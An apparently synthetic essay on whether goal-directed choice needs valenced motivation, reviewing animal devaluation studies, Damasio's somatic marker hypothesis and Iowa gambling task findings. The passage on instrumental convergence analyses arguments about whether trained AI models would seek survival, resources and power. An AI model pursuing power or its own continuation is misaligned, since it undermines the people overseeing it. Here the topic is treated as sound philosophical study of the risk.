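# Does goal-directed choice require valenced motivation, and what that implies for instrumental convergence

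## What the question means

Valence is the positive or negative character of a mental state. Toothache and fear have negative valence, and relief has positive valence. Psychologists call such states affect, a general term for emotions, moods and feelings of good or bad. Some neuroscientists and philosophers hold that choice depends on affect, so that an agent could not choose or pursue anything unless outcomes felt good or bad to it, or at least motivated it the way feelings do. In the best-known version, the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, bodily emotional responses mark options as good or bad.

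The same idea appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. If pursuing a goal requires affect, and machines have none, that worry looks misplaced. Whether it is misplaced depends largely on what people mean by "valence".

### Three senses of valence

Writers use "valence" for at least three things. Felt valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Evaluative valence is an internal signal that scores something as better or worse, whether or not anyone feels it. Motivational force is whatever turns a judgement that an outcome is good into action towards it.

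In ordinary life the three usually occur together, so one word seems enough, but they can separate. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* gives the example of eating a hot pepper that burns your mouth, then running to the fridge for milk even though you know that nothing has damaged your mouth. If you were eating peppers in a contest with a cash prize, the burning would be just as unpleasant, so felt valence would be negative. But because you want the money, you would rate eating another pepper above stopping, so evaluative valence would be positive. You may still be unable to make yourself pick up the pepper, in which case the motivational force is missing.

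Researchers do not clearly separate the senses of "valence". *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* (Walle and Dukes, 2023) reports an informal survey of 175 affective scientists. Asked to pick one description of valence, 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad". But when the same people rated each description from 0 to 100, "goal congruent/incongruent" and "a tendency to approach or avoid" each averaged about 40. These three properties are different and can conflict. Fear, for example, feels bad but can make an animal attack, run or freeze, so the feeling does not determine which way the animal moves.

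The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "valence" in the evaluative sense. In *On Valence* (2023), he argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, that it need not be conscious, and that almost every creature that can learn what is good for it has valence, including snails. His opponents, the imperativists, think valence is a kind of command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", directed at the experience itself. On their view, motivational force is part of what valence is. In writing on AI alignment, the *Valence series* of online posts uses the term for something closer to motivational than to hedonic valence. Readers who move between these literatures can easily apply a conclusion about one sense of the word to another.

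### Goal-directed action and how to test for it

Animal learning theory defines goal-directed action in a way that neither requires nor rules out feelings. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed when it is sensitive to changes in both the causal link between the action and its consequences and the value of those consequences. That is, the agent acts because it expects the action to produce an outcome and that outcome is currently worth having. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe this as a belief interacting with a desire.

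The standard test for sensitivity to value is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make an outcome less valuable and check whether the action that produced it declines. Perez and Dickinson describe an early success by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived free, whatever the rat did. The experimenters then removed the lever and paired one kind of pellet with induced sickness until the rat would no longer eat it. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced pellets. Rats that now refused the pellet they had earned pressed less than rats that refused the free one.

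All the rats had been sick and had developed an aversion to a food, so the difference between the groups must come from the link between the lever and a particular pellet, not from general malaise. Because no pellets arrived during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing produced something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food.

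Satiety can lower a reward's value, as sickness can. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then freely consumes one of the two until it has had enough. If it fills up on pellets, a goal-directed rat will press the lever less but keep pulling the chain. The review also describes contingency degradation, which tests whether the rat is sensitive to the causal link between pressing and reward. The experimenter starts delivering the reward whether or not the rat presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether the rat gets it, so the rat presses less.

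A habit can look identical to a goal-directed choice until the outcome loses its value. On the usual account, a stimulus triggers the habitual response regardless of the outcome, so a rat that has pressed a lever for long enough goes on pressing for food it will not eat. Balleine and Dezfouli note, however, that even an overtrained rat soon stops if the unwanted food actually arrives after each press. The training schedule matters too. In experiments that Perez and Dickinson review, some rats had a fixed chance of a pellet on every press, while for others a new pellet became available only after some time had passed. Even when both groups had the same chance of reward per press, making the pellets unwanted reduced pressing only in the rats whose pellets depended on the number of presses.

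*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a stranger case, a pigeon that had learned to peck at a light that signalled food. The experimenters then changed the rule so that any peck cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and eventually stopped. The light then signalled food again, so the pigeon went back to pecking, and it went through this cycle twice over 40 trials. Although pecking reliably lost it the food, anyone watching for a minute would say that the pigeon was pecking to get food.

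Failing the test proves less than passing it. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may keep pressing because it is confused or forgetful, or because it has trouble combining what it knows with what it wants. The outcome may also never have lost its value. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies in which people ate a food until they were full and then, in most cases, kept pressing a key to earn more of it. Earlier researchers had read this as habit, but a full person may want the snack for later. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, and made one outcome a loss, most of their 107 participants behaved in a goal-directed way, and the habit-like responses clustered among people for whom the devaluation had worked badly. Anyone who tries the test on a machine will likewise have to know that the outcome became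 worse for the system, and not just in the experimenter's description of it.

### Two arguments about seeking power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A machine that fetches coffee and a machine that proves theorems would both do better if they kept running and had more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that such means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents", and *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his statement of the thesis.

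Facts about motivation could undercut that conclusion in two ways, and people tend to run them together. Argument (a) goes as follows:

1. Goal-directed choice needs valenced motivation.
2. Trained AI models have no valenced motivation.
3. So trained models do not make goal-directed choices.
4. Only a system that makes goal-directed choices seeks power.
5. So trained models will not seek power.

A similar claim appears in popular writing. According to the Human Progress newsletter's reply to a reader, animals preserve themselves because natural selection shaped them to, and an AI system lacks this "motivational architecture" unless people build or evolve it. But the same outlet's essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* grants that the case for convergence requires no emotions, "just a thin layer of means–end reasoning".

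The first two premises of (a) are both plausible only if "valenced" means something different in each. If it means evaluative valence, premise 1 nearly follows from the definition of goal-directed action, since an action cannot track the current value of an outcome unless something in the agent registers that value. But premise 2 is then false of at least some trained systems. In model-based reinforcement learning, as Perez and Dickinson describe it, an agent learns which states follow from which actions and how valuable each state is, then searches this model for the best action. Such an agent has evaluative valence by design. If the value of an outcome in the model is lowered, the agent's next search will steer away from that outcome, much as the rat steers away from the lever. Whether a language model contains any such signal is a separate question, which cannot be answered by pointing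 out that it has no feelings.

Reading valence as motivational force doesn't help the argument either. Premise 1 then holds, because something has to turn an evaluation into an action, but a program that carries out its highest-scoring plan already has something that does this.

The remaining sense is felt valence. Many people would grant premise 2 in this sense, but premise 1 becomes the bold claim that nothing can pursue a goal without pleasant or unpleasant experiences. The devaluation experiments do not establish this claim, because they show that pressing depended on the pellet's value but not whether a feeling of disgust was responsible. Carruthers's view also gives the argument little support, since he allows unconscious valence. He reports that scientists increasingly accept valence as the common scale for intuitive decisions, but that only "some" extend this to all decisions. In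 an earlier paper, *Valence and Value* (2018), he says it may yet "turn out to be true" that valence helps to motivate every kind of intentional action.

So (a) works only if someone can show that choice requires valence that is felt. Even then, premise 4 is doubtful. A system could gather resources out of something like habit because training rewarded that behaviour, or people could hand control to it.

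Argument (b) is more modest:

1. For a wide range of final goals, power would raise the chances of success.
2. An agent acts on that fact only if it decides in a certain way: it has to consider plans that gain power, score plans by their outcomes, look far enough ahead for the power to pay off, and let the scores settle what it does.
3. Trained models may lack some of these features.
4. So the usefulness of power does not, by itself, show that trained models will seek it.

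Bostrom's formulation moves from what would help an agent to what agents are likely to pursue, and that step needs an assumption about how agents decide. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* makes this point, using "AI psychology" for anything that affects how the AI computes its next action, such as goals, rules of thumb or search procedures. Other critics do not dispute that assumption but question other parts of the argument. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper, grants that an imaginary AI called Sia has desires and asks how much would follow. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but questions how much it predicts, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,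 concludes that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in the strong form that the argument for catastrophe needs.

Argument (b) removes one reason to predict that models will be dangerous, but unlike (a), it does not imply that they will be harmless. Evidence that a given model does decide in the required way would restore that reason. Argument (b) is also not about feelings, and a system with no felt valence could meet every condition in its second premise.

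### Four jobs for affect, and what lesions can show

"Choice needs affect" is also vague about what affect is needed for. It might be needed to mark options, as when someone looking for a new flat feels that one is wrong as soon as she walks in and never considers it again. It might be needed to compare options, as when she weighs a quiet street against a short commute. It might be needed to set off action, since people sometimes decide on a flat and then fail to pick up the phone. Or it might be needed to select which goal to pursue, such as moving rather than spending the year learning the cello.

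Affect might be necessary for one of these jobs and irrelevant to another. Marking and comparing seem to require evaluative valence, and comparing also requires commensurable scores. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) note in *Levels of Valence* that theories of emotion recognise several kinds of valence, including pleasantness, helpfulness to one's goals and moral goodness, which fits poorly with the idea that choice uses a single scale. Setting off action requires motivational force, which Carruthers thinks can bypass valence altogether. On his account, seeing a bear produces the urge to run and the badness of the fear in parallel, from a common cause, so the urge does not depend on the badness. Selecting goals is the hardest of the four jobs to define, because scoring an outcome by how well it serves a goal presupposes that the agent already has one.

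Much of the evidence on these jobs comes from people with brain damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts the case of H.M., who had a severe inability to form new memories after an operation removed most of his hippocampus on both sides. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories. A brain scan of a healthy person shows only which regions are active during a task, while studies of brain damage can identify regions that are "necessary for (not just involved in)" a function (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023, *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*).

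That inference has limits even in humans. Strokes follow blood vessels, so they often damage neighbouring regions together, and Moore and colleagues stress that no lesion study can separate the functions of regions that are always damaged together. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, add that different people may use different sets of regions for the same ability, and that patients often recover as surviving circuits adapt. They ask whether a region was ever "necessary" if the function returns without it, and prefer the word "critical".

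Suppose damage to some region leaves patients with flat emotions and poor judgement. This would not show that they choose badly because they no longer feel, since the region might do two separate jobs, or the injury might have damaged two neighbouring regions. It would help to find a double dissociation, which *Methods matter* describes as one lesion impairing function A but sparing B, while a lesion elsewhere impairs B but spares A. If some patients lost their emotional responses and still chose well, while others kept the responses and chose badly, emotional response and good choice would have to be at least partly separate.

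No amount of this evidence about humans can show that every possible agent needs valenced motivation. A petrol car stops when its fuel line is cut, but that doesn't show whether a vehicle could run on a battery. The general claim needs a further argument that nothing else could do the job valenced motivation does in humans. A single working system without it would disprove the general claim and leave the finding about humans intact.

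## The somatic marker hypothesis and its tests

Damasio developed his hypothesis from patients he and his colleagues saw at the University of Iowa. These patients did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but their jobs, finances and friendships had deteriorated. They had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which researchers associate with valuing options. They also showed little emotion in situations where most people would show a lot. Damasio proposed that their reduced emotion explained their bad decisions.

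### The patient EVR

The best-known patient is a man called EVR in the medical literature and Elliot in Damasio's book *Descartes' Error*. He lost the vmPFC on both sides because of a brain tumour. In their critical review *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report that his working memory, attention and knowledge of social rules were normal, and that he did better than most people on many tests of intellect.

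In daily life, however, he had trouble with decisions. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote the original case report, in which EVR could spend hours deciding where to eat. He went over each restaurant's seating plan, menu and management, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't choose. He also put all his savings into a home-building business with a former coworker whom their company had fired, despite warnings from family and friends. The business failed and he went bankrupt.

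The patient still made choices. He deliberated far too long over small things, and he continued to act, sometimes disastrously. Retellings often reduce the case to a man who lost his emotions and with them the ability to decide. Even Dunn and colleagues write that he became "unable to make decisions", though they write in the next sentence that he tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners.

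Damasio's group studied the emotional side of the problem by measuring skin conductance. Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, and damp skin conducts electricity better, so electrodes on the hand can detect a response that the person never mentions. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes showing people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people responded to the disturbing pictures, and so did people with brain damage outside the frontal lobes. The vmPFC patients did not, but they responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their sweat glands evidently worked.

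The same people had flat responses and made bad decisions, and Damasio inferred that the flat responses helped cause the bad decisions. The picture experiment could not show whether flat responses ever occur without bad decisions, because he admitted to the vmPFC group only patients who already made bad decisions in real life. Including patients with the same damage but good judgement would have been informative.

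### How a marker would work

Suppose a woman lends money to a charming colleague who never repays her. The loss makes her stomach tighten and her heart speed up. The amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, helps to organise this bodily response. Her vmPFC then records a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. On Damasio's account, the vmPFC stores only the means of calling up the state when a similar situation arises, not the facts or the state itself.

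A year later another charming acquaintance asks her for a loan. She recalls relevant facts and imagines what might follow, and at nearly the same moment the stored link reactivates the old bodily pattern. This can happen by two routes. In the "body loop", her stomach tightens, and nerves signal this to the brain areas that map the body. In the "as-if" loop, signals from the vmPFC bypass the body and make those areas take on the pattern for a tight stomach, although her stomach hasn't tightened. Damasio thinks the body loop is the older mechanism and that people may now use the as-if loop more often.

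Either way, the bodily pattern accompanies the imagined outcome and marks it as bad. If she notices the pattern, she has a gut feeling that works as an alarm. Even if she doesn't, it can bias her thinking, for instance through the release of the neurotransmitter dopamine. She may drop the idea at once or pay more attention to how it could go wrong. Damasio argues that this leaves her fewer options to reason about, which is a great help when she starts with many and their consequences are uncertain.

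Damasio does not require a somatic marker to be felt. He writes that people make many daily decisions without feelings, although the bodily state or its stand-in in the brain may still influence them. In the terms used so far, a somatic marker is an evaluative signal that originates in the body and only sometimes involves felt valence.

He also thinks people can still choose when the markers are gone, but their options become "virtually equalized" and they have to reason through them one by one. This makes poorer use of past experience and leads to the "slow and error-prone" decisions he saw in his patients, or sometimes to random and impulsive ones. He expects losing the markers to make a great deal of difference in personal and social matters, but none where a person's past experience involved little emotion.

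### The Iowa gambling task

EVR's difficulties were obvious at home, but for years no laboratory test could detect them. Antoine Bechara and others in Damasio's group then devised a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player does not know the penalties in advance, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

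Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, print the schedule card by card. The first ten cards of each deck add up like this:

| Deck | Pays on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250, $350 | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 once | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50 five times | $500 − $250 = +$250 |
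| D | $50 | $250 once | $500 − $250 = +$250 |

So A and B cost the player $25 a card on average, and C and D earn $25 a card. To do well, a player has to give up the bigger immediate payments.

In the first study, in 1994, Bechara and his colleagues compared 44 healthy people with six vmPFC patients. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually shifted towards C and D, and settled on them about halfway through the game. The patients kept drawing mainly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. EVR played several times and never improved, whereas healthy people did better on later attempts.

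The group then recorded skin conductance during the game in seven patients and 12 healthy players. Both the patients and the healthy players responded after a win or a loss. After a while, the healthy players also began to respond in the few seconds before they turned a card, and more strongly when they were about to draw from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response. Damasio suggests that the response is the somatic marker, an early warning that steers people away from the bad decks.

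In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) also tested what players knew, by stopping ten healthy players and six patients at regular intervals to ask what was going on in the game. The healthy players reported a hunch at around card 50, on average, and by around card 80 most could explain which decks were good. But they had apparently begun to favour the good decks, and to sweat before drawing from the bad ones, before they had a hunch. About three of the ten never could explain the game but still played well. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them.

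Readers took two lessons from this. The more famous one was that people's bodies respond to which option is better before they consciously know it. The other was that knowing which option is better is not enough to make a person choose it. The evidence for the first lesson has held up much less well than the evidence for the second.

### What players know, and when

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa questions were too vague. Asked "Tell me all you know about what is going on", a player may keep quiet about a tentative idea. So they recruited 40 students, put the original questions to half of them, and gave the other half a detailed questionnaire, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. It asked players to rate each deck, to say which one they would pick if they had to stay with it for the rest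 of the game, and to estimate its payments and penalties. From the estimates the researchers could work out what a player ought to expect from a deck:

expected net per card = payment − (penalty cards in ten ÷ 10) × average penalty

A player who thinks deck B pays $100 a card and charges $1,250 on one card in ten should expect to lose $25 a card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25).

Maia and McClelland also changed what counts as a good choice. The Iowa group had counted any card from C or D as good, but the other decks are ahead early in the game. After eight cards from each, deck B has paid out $800 and deck D $400, and deck B's first penalty comes on the ninth card. A player who draws from B before then is following the evidence. Maia and McClelland therefore called a choice advantageous if it came from one of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far.

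By this measure, most players could identify one of the best decks every time the researchers asked, starting at card 20, and they did so more reliably than they chose it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. The exceptions, apart from a few early choices that looked like luck, were one player who had played at random for most of the game and another who could explain in words what was wrong with the bad decks. The students who got the original questions reproduced the statistically significant part of the Iowa results, so the extra knowledge seems to have come from better questions rather than better players. The evidence in the 1997 paper for good choices before any hunch had not reached statistical significance.

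Maia and McClelland showed that explaining how healthy people play this game doesn't require an unconscious bodily signal. Their results don't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices because, as they acknowledge, people can give an explanation when asked without having used it to decide.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis does not depend on unconscious choice. Its central claim, they wrote, is that an emotional signal, conscious or not, assists thinking. They also argued that if ordinary students know the best deck and often fail to choose it, as one of the new findings indicated, then something besides knowledge must affect what people do. They suggested emotion.

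The first part of this reply is fair, since Damasio had said in 1996 that markers could be conscious, but it gives up the result that made the 1997 paper famous. The second part is weaker. Maia and McClelland (2005) point out in their rejoinder that any player who is unsure of the payoffs should sometimes try a deck that currently looks worse, to learn more about it, so sensible exploration would also produce an uneven record of choices.

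The two groups also disagreed about timing. Bechara and colleagues held that the sweat response came too early for knowledge to have caused it. Maia and McClelland went back to their data and found that by card 50 at least 80% of their players knew that C and D were the good decks. They added that the Iowa experiment had found no statistically significant difference in skin conductance before that point. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded players' skin conductance and used better questions to probe their knowledge after every ten cards. The players did well and typically began to show partial knowledge around card 20, but their anticipatory response did not distinguish good decks from bad at any stage.

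### What the sweat response measures

Even when healthy players do sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, it isn't clear what they are responding to. In the original game, the bad decks also have larger payments and larger penalties, so drawing from them is more exciting whatever the outcome. Tomb and colleagues (2002) separated the size of the payoffs from whether a deck was good or bad by giving the good decks the larger payments and penalties. According to Maia and McClelland, players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks but still chose them more often. A player who treated the sweating as a warning would have avoided the good decks.

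The Iowa group answered that in the new version the skin conductance response might reflect a positive marker, an attraction to the good decks. This is possible, since skin conductance rises with pleasant excitement as well as with dread. But then neither a player nor an experimenter could tell from skin conductance alone whether an option is good or bad. Another bodily signal would have to carry that information, and Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had not identified one.

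Later work is mixed, though more of it goes against the hypothesis. In *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* (Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues, 2019), 29 healthy adults played without a time limit. The 15 who responded more strongly before bad decks drew an average of 56 of their 100 cards from the good decks, against 49 for the other 14. We would expect this difference if markers help people choose, but also if some players understood the game better and so both chose well and felt uneasy before a bad card.

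Other researchers have tested the hypothesis with tasks other than the card game. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which people decided how far to pump up a balloon. The studies found little evidence that physiological reactions shaped those decisions. In 2023, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a task in which the chances of each outcome shifted over time. Several tests based on skin conductance failed to support the hypothesis. The paper does not conclude that the hypothesis is false, since a prediction can fail because either the theory or another assumption behind the test is wrong. For example, skin conductance is only one of the bodily changes that might serve as a marker.

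### Changing the order of the cards

The problems with the sweat evidence don't explain why the patients chose badly, three of them even though they knew better. Bechara's group called this "myopia for the future", meaning that the patients saw the immediate $100 but not the later losses. As Maia and McClelland point out, that description doesn't fit the game very well. A card from deck B shows its full gain and loss as soon as the player turns it over, so somebody who cared only about the next card should still learn to avoid decks that lose money on average.

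They favoured another explanation, impaired reversal learning. Decks A and B look better at first, so a player has to form a preference for them and then give it up. vmPFC patients are bad at this kind of reversal even in much simpler tasks. In a 1994 experiment by Rolls and colleagues, people with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes saw one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. They earned a point for touching one pattern and for leaving the other alone. The patients learned this, but when the rule switched, they went on responding in the old way even though they could say that it had switched. Fellows and Farah later found that patients whose damage was confined to the vmPFC also learned normally but were impaired at reversal.

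Fellows and Farah (2005) then applied the idea to the gambling task. They kept the same cards in each deck but changed their order so that A and B no longer had an early advantage. Players still faced uncertainty and had to learn from wins and losses, and they still had to choose $50 cards over $100 ones. The vmPFC patients now performed about as well as healthy people.

This is probably the most damaging result for the somatic marker account of the task. If patients choose badly because they lack markers, they should choose badly from the reordered decks too. Patient groups in this kind of research are small, so failing to find a difference is not conclusive, although the original deficit was large enough to show up in six people.

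Bechara and colleagues replied that reversing a habit requires a "stop" signal, which they considered emotional and therefore a somatic marker. They noted that many vmPFC patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. They also reported that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. A model fitted to the patients' choices suggested that the most recent card influenced those choices more than the deck's whole history did.

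The card-sorting point is the weakest of these. That test mostly requires a shift from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, and Maia and McClelland cite evidence that this ability depends on a different part of the frontal lobes from reversal learning. The idea of an emotional stop signal is harder to dismiss, because it would explain why patients fail the original task and pass the reordered one. But it makes the hypothesis much narrower. Markers would help people drop an option that has gone bad, whereas Damasio had proposed that they help with complicated decisions in general.

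Dunn and colleagues describe an earlier variant of the task in which the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger rewards later on. The patients still did badly, and the Iowa group took this as evidence that the patients were insensitive to future gains as well as losses. But the good decks in this variant look bad at first, so players again have to reverse a first impression.

Maia and McClelland concede that reversal learning doesn't explain why a patient who can say that the rule has changed would keep following the old one. Bechara and colleagues think that emotion normally helps people act on what they know, and that the patients lack this help. They also ask why patients who know which decks are bad don't sweat before drawing from them, if knowledge causes the sweating. Maia and McClelland answer that the injury may have cut the connections from knowledge to both behaviour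 and the sweat response. In that case, neither the poor choices nor the missing sweat response would cause the other. The behaviour of three patients can't settle which explanation is right.

Poor performance on the task also doesn't necessarily mean that someone lacks markers. People with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, which matters for working memory, do poorly as well. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reports the same for people with schizophrenia, gambling disorder and several other conditions.

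### Healthy players and deck B

The task is usually scored as the number of cards from decks C and D minus the number from A and B, which doesn't show which of the two bad decks a player chose. In *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2007) looked at the four decks separately and described a "prominent deck B" phenomenon, in which healthy players avoid deck A but keep choosing deck B, although both lose the same amount. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite an earlier review in which players chose deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies.

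The likely reason is that deck B wins nine times out of ten. Deck D does too, so a player who mainly wants to avoid frequent losses will like both. Deck C also fits this explanation. Five of its first ten cards carry a penalty, but each of these penalties is $50 and each card pays $50, so the player breaks even on those cards.

Chiu and Lin tested this by increasing the amounts so that the penalties in deck C produced real losses, while keeping each deck's total over ten cards the same. Forty-eight students played the new version twice. If they cared about the long-run result, they should have preferred C to A, but they chose the two about equally often and preferred B and D to both. Whether a deck made or lost money overall had no significant effect on their choices, even the second time. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) again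 found that immediate gains and losses drew players into short-sighted choices.

Healthy players' return to deck B is a problem for the Iowa group, which had used healthy people as its example of what working markers can achieve. These players presumably had working markers, and a loss of $1,250 should have left a strong one. Their choices are also a problem for Maia and McClelland, because a player who knows that deck B loses money has no good reason to keep choosing it, apart from a little exploration.

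A simple rule of staying with a deck after a win and leaving it after a loss would produce much of this behaviour. In the original game, a player following this rule would often abandon deck A and rarely have cause to leave the other three. Latibeaudiere and colleagues report that a model based on the rule fitted people's choices better than one well-known learning model and about as well as another. They also think players may combine such a rule with what they learn about the decks over time. If so, ordinary performance on the task depends less on foresight, emotional or otherwise, than the Iowa group assumed.

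### Choosing without signals from the body

The studies described so far mostly record bodily signals and test whether they accompany good choices. A more direct test is to see how people play when their bodies cannot send these signals normally, or at all.

North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the gambling task to people whose injuries high in the spinal cord had cut off most sensation from below the neck. They did about as well as uninjured players. Signals from the body could still have influenced their choices, since the vagus nerve carries information from the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones reach the brain through the blood.

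Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, studied people with pure autonomic failure, a disease in which the nerves that adjust heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate. The sweat response that Bechara measured depends on these nerves, as do many of the other changes that Damasio counts as part of emotion. The patients showed no impairment on the gambling task either.

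Together, these two studies make it hard to believe that people need the body loop to play the game well. That would fit an objection by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, which Maia and McClelland repeat. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a region that helps select actions, so sending a signal out to the sweat glands and stomach and then reading it back would be a slow and noisy way to deliver the same message.

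Damasio's hypothesis survives these results because he had allowed for the as-if loop from the start. If the brain can simulate a bodily reaction, a person whose body no longer reacts may still have markers. Oddly, Bechara and colleagues made little of this in their 2005 reply, mentioning the loop only when quoting a definition from *Descartes' Error*, which says that markers may "on occasion" be unconscious and use the loop. By 1996 Damasio had gone further, suggesting that the as-if loop might be the more common route.

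Whether the as-if loop makes the theory untestable depends on the version of the theory. As a claim about the body, it becomes close to untestable. Sweating before drawing from a bad deck counts as support, and the as-if loop can explain why some players choose well without sweating. The other concessions have a similar effect. If players feel nothing, the marker can have been unconscious. If they respond to the good decks, it can have been positive, and if reordering the cards removes the deficit, markers can be stop signals. Each of these explanations is reasonable on its own, but together they leave few results that a supporter would have to accept as a failure of the theory.

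As a claim about the brain, though, the hypothesis can still be tested. The as-if loop produces a bodily pattern in the areas that map the body, including the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from the internal organs. If those areas could no longer produce such patterns and a person still chose well under uncertainty, that would count against even the as-if version. Maia and McClelland suggest another approach. The vmPFC may have separate outputs for bodily reactions and for guiding behaviour, and natural injuries usually destroy both. They cite a double dissociation in the amygdala, where one part governs automatic bodily reactions and another controls learned actions. The same finding in the vmPFC would suggest that patients such as EVR lost both functions, and that the loss of bodily reactions did not cause their poor decisions.

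A supporter could still say that the signal running directly from the vmPFC to the striatum is a somatic marker, because it marks options as good or bad. But at that point nothing about it is somatic. A few lines of arithmetic can do the same job. Merchán-Clavellino and colleagues fitted their players' choices with several learning models, one of which keeps a running estimate for each deck and updates it after each card from that deck:

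new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The full model gives losses a different weight from gains, but unweighted dollar amounts are enough to show how it works. If every estimate starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate for deck B is about $57 after eight cards worth $100 each. The estimate for deck D is about $28 after eight cards worth $50 each, so the model is more likely to choose B. The ninth card of deck B pays $100 and costs $1,250. The estimate for B drops to about −$64, and the model is now more likely to choose D.

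The estimate stores the effects of past outcomes, is retrieved whenever the same option reappears, and biases the choice. It is evaluative valence in the plainest sense. The model has no body, real or simulated, and there is no reason to think it feels anything. If the estimate counts as a somatic marker, then the claim that choice needs somatic markers means little more than that choosing well requires some record of which options have turned out well.

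In 2006, Dunn and colleagues found reasonable support for the set of brain regions that Damasio had proposed, but too little evidence that feedback from the body causes people to choose well. They thought simpler explanations could account for the gambling results, and concluded that the hypothesis needed more support to remain tenable. By 2018, PubMed held more than 800 articles on the gambling task, but Chiu, Huang and colleagues, in *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task*, still listed it as an open question whether skin conductance could serve as a critical index of somatic markers. Latibeaudiere and colleagues (2025) expect emotion, conscious knowledge and behaviour to interact, and suggest that thinking plays a larger part in the task than researchers first supposed.

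### From better choices to any choice at all

If all these objections fail and Damasio is right about EVR, then emotion helps people choose well when outcomes are uncertain and they can't work everything out. His own account of life without markers does not support the stronger conclusion that many people who cite him want, that without emotion there would be no choice. He describes people who reason slowly, overlook the lessons of experience and sometimes act on impulse, but who still choose. In the gambling task, the patients turned over 100 cards like everyone else, and they even moved away from a deck after it had cost them money.

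Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that emotion can also disrupt choice, and that in certain tasks vmPFC patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people. This is expected if emotion is a useful but fallible guide to decisions, but hard to explain if emotion is what makes decisions possible.

Still, these patients don't prove the opposite, that people can choose with no affect at all, because they had not lost all emotion. Their skin conductance rose normally when they won or lost money, but they lacked the response beforehand. Someone who believes that choice depends on affect could say that EVR's remaining reactions were enough to keep him acting, though not enough to keep him out of trouble. But to support that view, one would want patients who stop choosing or acting when their emotions fade, whereas EVR still drove from restaurant to restaurant and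 invested his savings against everyone's advice.

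## Comparing options after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

EVR could describe every restaurant in detail and still not pick one. That looks like trouble comparing options, which researchers can study without measuring emotion. They ask patients which of two colours or two chocolate bars they prefer. Unlike the gambling task, these choices have no hidden penalties and require no learning.

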